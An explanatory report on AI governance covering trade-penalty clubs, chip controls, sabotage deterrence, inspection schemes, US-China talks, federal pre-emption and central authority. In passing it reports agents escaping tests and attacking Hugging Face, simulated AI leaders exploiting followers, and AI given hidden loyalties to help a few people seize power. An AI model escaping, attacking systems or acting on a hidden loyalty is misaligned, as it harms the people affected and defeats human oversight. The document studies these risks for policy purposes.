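A club of states gives its members benefits that it withholds from outsiders. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, countries did little without a penalty, but a small tariff attracted most of them when the required carbon price was modest. Clubs with a high carbon price were much harder to keep together.

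The same reasoning applies to restraint in AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that restraint costs a state 10 and that outsiders lose 3 per cent of the value of their trade with members. A state whose trade with members is worth 200 loses only 6 by staying out, so it stays out, while a state whose trade is worth 400 would lose 12, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice once a state's trade with members is worth a little over 333.

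Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the states that haven't joined. Suppose states A, B and C trade 400, 250 and 150 respectively with the club's founders, and each pair of the three trades 100.

| State | Loss outside before anyone joins | Loss outside once the states above it have joined |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 10.5 |

A joins first, which makes it worthwhile for B to join, and then for C. If A traded only 300 with the founders, it would lose 9 by staying outside, and nobody would join first. But if all three joined together, none would want to leave, because A would lose 15 by leaving, B 13.5 and C 10.5. A treaty could get all three to join by taking effect only once they had all ratified it.

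A large economy with its own frontier developers can refuse to join. Suppose restraint would cost it 100 and its trade with members is worth 1,500. A 3 per cent penalty on that trade would cost it only 45, so it would stay out. The penalty would have to exceed about 6.7 per cent before joining cost it less than staying out.

The large economy can also retaliate. If A, B and C each trade 50 with it, and it takes 3 per cent of that from club members, membership costs each of them 11.5 instead of 10. C is now better off leaving. Once C has left, B would lose only 10.5 outside the club, so B leaves too and only A stays.

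This is a serious weakness for AI, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers and are among the countries most able to retaliate. Members may also tire of enforcing the penalty. A tariff brings in revenue, but a ban on foreign AI services deprives the members' own businesses of useful products.

### The Montreal Protocol

Trade penalties have worked in at least one global agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, its members banned imports of CFCs from non-members. They later banned exports of CFCs to non-members, and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the treaty's limits. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

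Countries also had reasons besides trade measures to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 rich countries agreed to a fund that would pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined in the following two years. Chemical companies could profit from developing and selling substitutes for CFCs. The US government expected the health benefits of a phase-out to far exceed its costs. Nobody knows how many countries would have joined because of the trade measures alone, but the case shows that penalties and payments can work together.

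States would probably give up much more by restraining AI than they did by phasing out CFCs, because a more capable model has no substitute that is equally useful and known to be safe. Staying outside an AI agreement might also give a country a lasting military lead, a bigger advantage than the sales gained by continuing to make CFCs.

Cheating is also easier to detect in the atmosphere than in a data centre. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had unexpectedly risen. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities took action against illegal production, and emissions fell. The scientists could measure the air without permission, whereas an AI agreement would depend far more on what states let each other inspect.

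### Restricting chips

States can also act on a rival directly, by restricting its chips, sharing benefits with it or threatening to disable its projects.

| Instrument | Intended response | What states must verify | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The rival trains fewer or weaker models | Where chips go and who uses them remotely | The rival cuts off other essential supplies |
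| Shared benefits | The laggard gives up a dangerous project | That it has no secret project, and that the leader keeps sharing | The laggard uses what it has received to resume racing |
| Threats of sabotage | The rival abandons a bid for dominance | How close the rival is to succeeding | Counter-attacks and possibly war |

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also puts pressure on other governments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related recipients. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it helps enforce American ones. They may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

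This resembles jurisdictional certification with the United States as the only certifier, except that the United States judges countries by whether they keep chips from China, not by whether they make their developers careful. The rule can also hurt friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have US approval.

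US export controls on chips give China even less reason to be careful, because they would stay in place however much its developers improved safety. A penalty changes behaviour only if the target can avoid it by acting differently. The United States could offer licences in return for safeguards it can verify. It already licenses some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 chips, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

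China can retaliate through its control of critical minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November.

### Sharing the benefits

A leader can instead reward a laggard for not racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They name the pact after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

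Suppose a laggard expects to gain 10 by racing, and the leader would lose 30 if it did. Both are better off if the laggard agrees not to race in return for a package that is worth more than 10 to the laggard and requires the leader to give up less than 30. If the laggard gets closer and expects to gain 40, the leader will no longer offer enough. If the laggard falls so far behind that the leader would lose almost nothing if it raced, the leader has little reason to offer anything. Stafford and Trager likewise find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

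The leader should share gradually, so that each side has something to lose by breaking the pact. It must also choose benefits that do not help the laggard race. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A general-purpose AI model is even easier to divert. The leader could run the model on its own servers, sell access cheaply, and cut off that access if the laggard cheated. But the laggard might fear depending on a rival that could cut it off for other reasons.

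The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Most countries have accepted inspections and forgone nuclear weapons under the treaty, which promises help with civilian nuclear power in return. That help explains only part of the treaty's success, because many of these countries also had a powerful ally's protection or feared sanctions.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

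In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will not let a rival build an AI that could dominate them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a state to respond to such a project first with spying, then with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from building such an AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

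The two-developer example shows roughly how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose the developers are states, and successful sabotage removes the extra 30 of the prize that speed brings. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, the gain from speed falls from 25 to 25 − 30*p*. Care is then the better choice only if sabotage succeeds more than five times in six.

Sabotage and air strikes have failed to stop some nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on an AI project might also fail, because its developers could copy the model to another site beforehand.

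Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas this scheme requires it to strike before its rival has done anything so clear. A state that overestimates its rival's progress might attack an ordinary project. An attack by runaway agents, like the one on Hugging Face, might also look like sabotage by a government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and being more open about AI projects. These measures would reduce the danger, but rivals that could agree on them might also be able to agree on limits. The threat is more useful as a reason to accept inspections than as a substitute for them.

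### Checking on another state

Arms control shows how much verification matters. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it. A stolen or hidden AI model would be harder to detect than a missile because it fits on a few disks.

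Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how states use advanced chips, which are easier to count than models. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to confirm the record. If one chip in 1,000 held traces of a forbidden run, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such chip 95 per cent of the time.

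Random sampling works only if inspectors know about every chip. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory, but states already own many untracked chips and could hide some of them. The method also covers training but not tests of finished models, such as the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped. States would worry that inspectors might steal their models or find targets for sabotage. They could reduce this risk by letting inspectors run agreed checks using equipment that never leaves the site, although both sides would have to trust the equipment.

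Even without inspections, states can use satellites to observe a rival's large data centres and their power supplies. They can then estimate how much computing power the rival could have, but they can't tell what it is doing with it.

### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun talking about AI but have not agreed on any limits. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their almost identical statements. The main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI".

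The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China would share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A direct channel could keep a government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But a country can't send an alert until somebody knows whose agents they are, and OpenAI did not know for days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

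Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement, as Bessent described it, also doesn't specify which decisions a human must make or how either side would check the other's compliance. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

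The AI dialogue between the United States and China is part of wider economic talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and its next round was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (in Chinese). Because the talks are linked, the two governments could trade access to chips for verified safeguards, but a dispute over chips could also end the talks on safety. Bessent's department helped to write the export rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's account of that meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

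The trade truce between the United States and China runs until January 10, 2027, and their leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Sharing test methods and incident alerts could help each government judge the danger and believe the other's warnings. But neither government would yet lose anything by letting its developers go faster.

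## Several law-makers in one country

In the United States, Congress shares the power to make AI law with fifty state legislatures. President Trump's administration wants Congress to stop the states from regulating how companies build AI. This would be pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Whether pre-emption is a good idea depends partly on how well several law-makers can govern one industry.

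### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance is rule-making by several partly independent authorities, none of which has full control. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described it in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), when reformers wanted to merge the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of American urban areas. The three scholars replied that no single size of government suits every problem. A neighbourhood can run its own playground, but polluted air drifts across a whole region. Separate authorities could compete, sign contracts with one another, and take their disputes to court.

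Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, reviewed later evidence in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). She and her colleagues compared police forces in several US cities and never found a large department that consistently outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. She also studied a groundwater basin near Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping out so much water that the sea was seeping in. The users went to court, negotiated a limit for each user, and created a public district to refill the basin. A watermaster reported how much everyone pumped.

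The water users had several advantages. They knew the basin well, and a failure would have ruined their own supply. Each could check whether the others kept to their limits, a court could enforce the agreement, and the damage came slowly enough for them to correct mistakes.

### How well frontier AI fits

State law-makers have few of these advantages with frontier AI. Agents that escape from a test in California can damage a company anywhere, so the state's voters suffer only part of the harm from a weak law. Local knowledge also helps less, because most of the expertise is inside a few companies.

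Supporters of state law often argue that it lets states experiment. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, describes states as laboratories of democracy. But experiments work only if states try different rules and see different results. If developers follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they will be equally careful in every state. Disasters are also too rare for states to compare how well their rules prevent them. States can still learn about smaller matters, such as whether a 72-hour deadline produces more useful incident reports than a 15-day one.

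States also cannot correct a mistake that has led to an irreversible disaster. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who defends state AI laws, wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, but wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

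### Large groups and the threat to leave

Competition between governments works partly through exit, because people and companies can move if they dislike the rules. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies when the threat of exit keeps leaders honest. In its model, people can act alone or join a group whose leader decides for them. Running a group has a fixed cost, *κ*, which its *m* members share equally. Each follower also loses *ℓ* a round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile if the saving, *κ* − *κ*/*m*, is at least *ℓ*.

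The leader can exploit a follower, gaining *d* in each of the *L* rounds before anyone may leave. The follower then notices and leaves with probability *α*. This costs the leader *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round, because fewer members share the fixed cost. If *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, the leader has no reason to exploit anyone when

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ / (*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)).

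With *κ* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, *δ* = 0.99, *L* = 5 and *α* = 1, a group is worth joining if it has at least three members, and its leader stays honest if it has at most seven. Thirty people who all want an honest leader therefore need at least five groups. Leaders of larger groups have less reason to stay honest because they lose less when a member leaves, only 1/870 a round in a group of 30 compared with 1/42 in a group of seven. If exploited followers left only half the time, the largest group with an honest leader would have five members.

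Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used these values in ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents playing for 20 periods. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. Half the simulations began with one leader in charge of everybody, and half with every agent alone. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but they did not last. Groups grew too large, leaders exploited followers, followers left, and new groups formed. Leaders took 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation when agents began alone and 104 per cent when they began under one leader. In the second case, followers did worse than if they had stayed independent.

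The researchers also gave 1,988 of the leaders' decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. It started new exploitation in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, most of its written explanations mentioned that other members would replace those who left.

These simulations provide almost no evidence about real governments. The agents had no courts, elections or constitution, and the rules forced exploited followers to leave, which citizens often cannot do. Each agent also belonged to only one group at a time, so the simulations leave out the overlapping authorities that Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren considered central.

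The theory suggests that competition between states helps developers more than bystanders. A state with only a few frontier developers would miss any one of them, so its officials have reason to listen when one threatens to leave. They would hardly notice if one resident left for fear of an accident, and moving would not protect that resident from an AI agent in another state.

### One state's law across the country

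A developer can't escape a state's law by moving if the law applies to everyone who sells there. Suppose a developer earns 12 in California, which requires a precaution (the figures are invented). Adopting the precaution nationwide would cost 8, and keeping a separate, more careful version for California would cost 10. The developer does best to adopt the precaution everywhere. If the first state to require it had been one where the developer earned only 1, the developer would have left that state. But once California has acted, a small state can copy its rule at almost no extra cost to the developer. A rule about training spreads even more easily, because a developer can't train one model carefully for some customers and carelessly for others.

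The US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate conduct in others. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI objected to the law's coverage of any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork and refused to treat state laws as invalid merely because they change business practices elsewhere.

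States have copied California's frontier law more than they have undercut it. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, and Fiefia's bill in Utah used California's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day reporting deadline. States compete harder over tax breaks for data centres, because a data centre can serve the same customers from another state.

The federal government can also discourage copying. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Fiefia's bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The letter may not have been the only reason it failed. Supporting AI regulation did not end Fiefia's career, as he later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary.

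### What differing rules cost

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is the best-known figure in the debate about differing state laws, but it does not measure what developers pay to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of the estimated saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most had nothing to do with frontier developers.

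Rules that differ only in strictness are fairly easy to combine. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, though it may have to fill in two forms. Contradictory rules are harder to combine. At a panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

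Small companies suffer most from fixed costs. If each of the 50 states had its own frontier law and compliance cost $2 million a year per state, a developer would pay $100 million a year. That is about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. So far only three states have such laws, and they exempt smaller developers from most duties.

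### Pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can displace state law by passing a statute, but the president cannot do so alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes several other approaches that the administration and members of the House have tried since.

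| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Direct the Justice Department to sue states, and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but displaces no state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Treat state AI laws as void where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposal |
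| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Displace only state laws that protect people less than the bill does | Outline |

The executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force, which is separate from the Justice Department's newer task force on AI misuse. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) stresses that creating the task force does not change any company's legal duties. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid. The department joined xAI's case against Colorado, arguing that the state's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. A lawsuit can therefore put pressure on a state even if no court decides whether the federal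 government was right.

The White House would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers. But it believes states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). Many state politicians, including some Republicans, disagree. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in an early draft of the federal bill.

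Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that large technology companies have increasingly lobbied for a single national standard. Safety groups have judged each bill by its terms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling pre-emption in the June draft a "generational mistake". In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill for its narrower pre-emption and strong audit rules.

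The midterm elections changed the prospects for both kinds of bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can now block a law that Trump wants. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may also advance her revised FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. But Democrats still need Republican help to pass their own laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

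### A floor or a ceiling

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is a limit that they may not. If federal law required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a state could set a shorter deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

| State's own deadline | Deadline under a federal floor | Deadline under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
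| 48 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |

In November, California's expert panel recommended a 48-hour deadline. With a floor that states could exceed, a developer that operates nationwide would probably plan for California's deadline, so the strictest large state would still in effect set the deadline for everyone. It is a fair objection that people in other states have no vote in California, though they would share in the protection.

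A ceiling can still be stricter than the laws it replaces. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill would have required the largest developers to accept continuous independent assessment, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and audit rules. The commerce secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that disobeyed could have been fined up to $10 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could have enforced the reporting and audit rules, so enforcement would have remained partly dispersed even though Congress wrote the rules.

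The main danger of a ceiling is that states can't respond when conditions change. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 25 from speed, so a federal expected penalty of 30 is enough to deter speeding. If more capable AI raised that gain to 40, a large state could add a penalty of 11 under a floor, but under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress. To limit this problem, the June draft would have ended its freeze after three years, but Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

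A floor creates its own legal uncertainty, because somebody has to decide which law protects people more. If a state replaced annual audits with much larger fines, a court might need years to decide whether its law survived. The Clean Air Act contains a compromise for car emissions. California can seek federal permission to set stricter limits, and other states can choose California's limits or the federal ones, but cannot write a third set. Congress could do something similar for AI, or set common definitions and reporting forms while letting states demand more. Either approach would save companies much of the cost of differing rules without making Congress the only body able to respond to a new danger.

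### Lobbying one legislature or fifty

Pre-emption also changes where companies need political influence. Without it, one large state can affect developers nationwide, so opponents of regulation have to block strict laws in every large state. If they have an 80 per cent chance of success in each of five states, and the outcomes are independent, they succeed in all five only about a third of the time. A federal ceiling lets them concentrate on Congress. Once the ceiling passes, it is also hard to repeal, because that requires another bill and any bill is hard to get through Congress.

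State legislatures have weaknesses too. Many have part-time members who have few staff and may rely on lobbyists for technical advice. But lobbying does not always succeed. In Connecticut, the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

Election spending instead helps to choose the legislators. Two networks spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

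| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

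The success rates are poor evidence of how much money affects elections, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent $8 million against its best-known target, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat might still discourage other state legislators from writing such laws, since few of them could expect $15 million of help.

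Neither network represents the general public. Carson, who opposed the June draft, also co-founded Public First, and a developer that pays for stricter rules may prefer ones that suit its own methods. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Obernolte, who co-wrote the main federal bill, is therefore indebted to donors who oppose a patchwork of state laws. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, architects of the California and Colorado laws, who will join the House when Congress takes up pre-emption again in January.

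## Comparison with a single controlling authority

Even a federal law that displaced every state's rules would let companies decide which AI models to build. Some politicians and researchers want one body to make that decision, or at least have the power to overrule it. They have proposed a national licensing agency, a single national development project, and an international authority that could inspect AI work and forbid it.

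### Three kinds of central authority

A licensing agency lets companies develop AI only with its permission. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence with this role (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

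The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill's main terms. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. It generally counts a model as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train or modify an advanced model. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

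After the pause, a company would need authorisation to develop an advanced model and separate approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet or make its owner disable it. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to give the department complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure. How much this would centralise the industry depends on whether the department could turn away a company that met its published standards.

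The bill is still in committee, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for new AI rules but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Congress is reluctant to centralise even its own work on AI. Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

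Under a single national project, the government would merge the leading companies' work or close every project except one. The aim would usually be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A government might centralise development in this way to pool computing power and to keep powerful models away from terrorists and rival states. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

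An international authority could inspect and forbid AI work without building AI itself. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty that halts the development of superhuman AI. They have suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead explores the idea of governments developing AGI together.

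In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work and inspected the rest. No country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

### The vulnerable world

The best-known argument for central authority compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom writes that humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

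Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

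Incentives could fail against a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, the police would have to stop about 8,000 people beforehand. To make this possible, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

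In other cases, ordinary motives are enough to cause a disaster. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculation had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, which only ten more years of study could rule out. The scientists might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He recommends strong global governance for such cases, because states with good reasons to take the risk cannot rely on one another to refrain.

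Finally, everyone might agree to use a technology because they underestimate its danger. A central authority does not solve this problem by itself, because it could make the same mistake on everyone's behalf.

AI could be dangerous in all of these ways. An open-weight model that helped anyone build a biological weapon would resemble the easy bomb. A race between developers resembles the Manhattan Project, except that a government can change the payoffs for companies in its territory. Incentives are therefore more likely to restrain a domestic race than a determined terrorist or a rival state.

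Bostrom also warns against waiting until the danger is obvious. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament. A dangerous AI model might give governments much less time. They could build surveillance powers in advance and keep them mostly unused, but he accepts that a later government could abuse them. He leaves open whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the dangers.

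### When one defector is enough

No court, insurer or regulator can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation. If one careless developer could cause such a disaster, incentives have to work on every developer every year. If ten developers each have a 99 per cent chance of complying in any year, the chance that all of them comply for ten years is about 37 per cent.

This is a strong argument against relying on incentives alone, but a ban can fail for the same reason. A 20-year prison sentence is also an expected penalty, because developers serve it only if they are caught. A central authority does better only if it can stop dangerous work before it succeeds, for example by cutting off access to chips. To do that, it needs inspectors, good information and power over every large data centre, including those abroad.

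### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but describes this conclusion as tentative and very uncertain. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where some readers disagreed.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought argues that regulation could also restrain this race, and that rivals can improve safety by scrutinising each other's systems. Merging American projects might also lead China to merge its own, which would intensify the race between the two countries.

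One reader compared AGI projects to draws from Bostrom's urn. Each project that builds an AGI risks producing one that does not share human aims. If that risk is 5 per cent per project and the risks are independent, five projects have about a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous AGI. The reader concluded that humanity should draw from the urn as few times as possible.

One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. One responsible company might find a reliable method and share it, or produce evidence of danger that convinced its rivals to be careful. The reader doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors, and thought that attacking would be easier for dangerous AIs than defending would be for safe ones. If the reader is right, the number of projects matters most. But a single project that builds five AGIs also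 takes the risk five times, so limiting the number of attempts to build AGI may matter more.

The same reader raised the concern that several projects might be less secure than one. Suppose a spy would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model, but a 33 per cent chance against each of three projects. The chance of stealing at least one of the three models would then be 70 per cent. One of the essay's authors replied that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects well. A merged project might also employ more people whom spies could recruit, for instance 1,000 where three separate companies would have 100 each.

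Both sides made reasonable assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities that would settle the argument. In a later exchange, one of the essay's authors still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them refuse. Forethought argues that AI much more capable than today's could remove this safeguard. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A company's chief executive could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that each generation passes to the next, including the systems an army eventually buys. A few people could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military systems.

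A single project would make all of this easier. It would have no competitor with enough expertise to discover a hidden loyalty, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also work closely with the head of government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but whoever ran it might later ignore them, whereas separate companies check each other whatever the rules are, as long as they stay in business.

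The danger remains speculative because it depends on abilities that AI does not yet have. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but Forethought calls this deception basic and easy to discover. Having multiple projects gives only partial protection, since one company's executives could attempt a coup even while other companies exist. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that independent groups look for hidden loyalties. It advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

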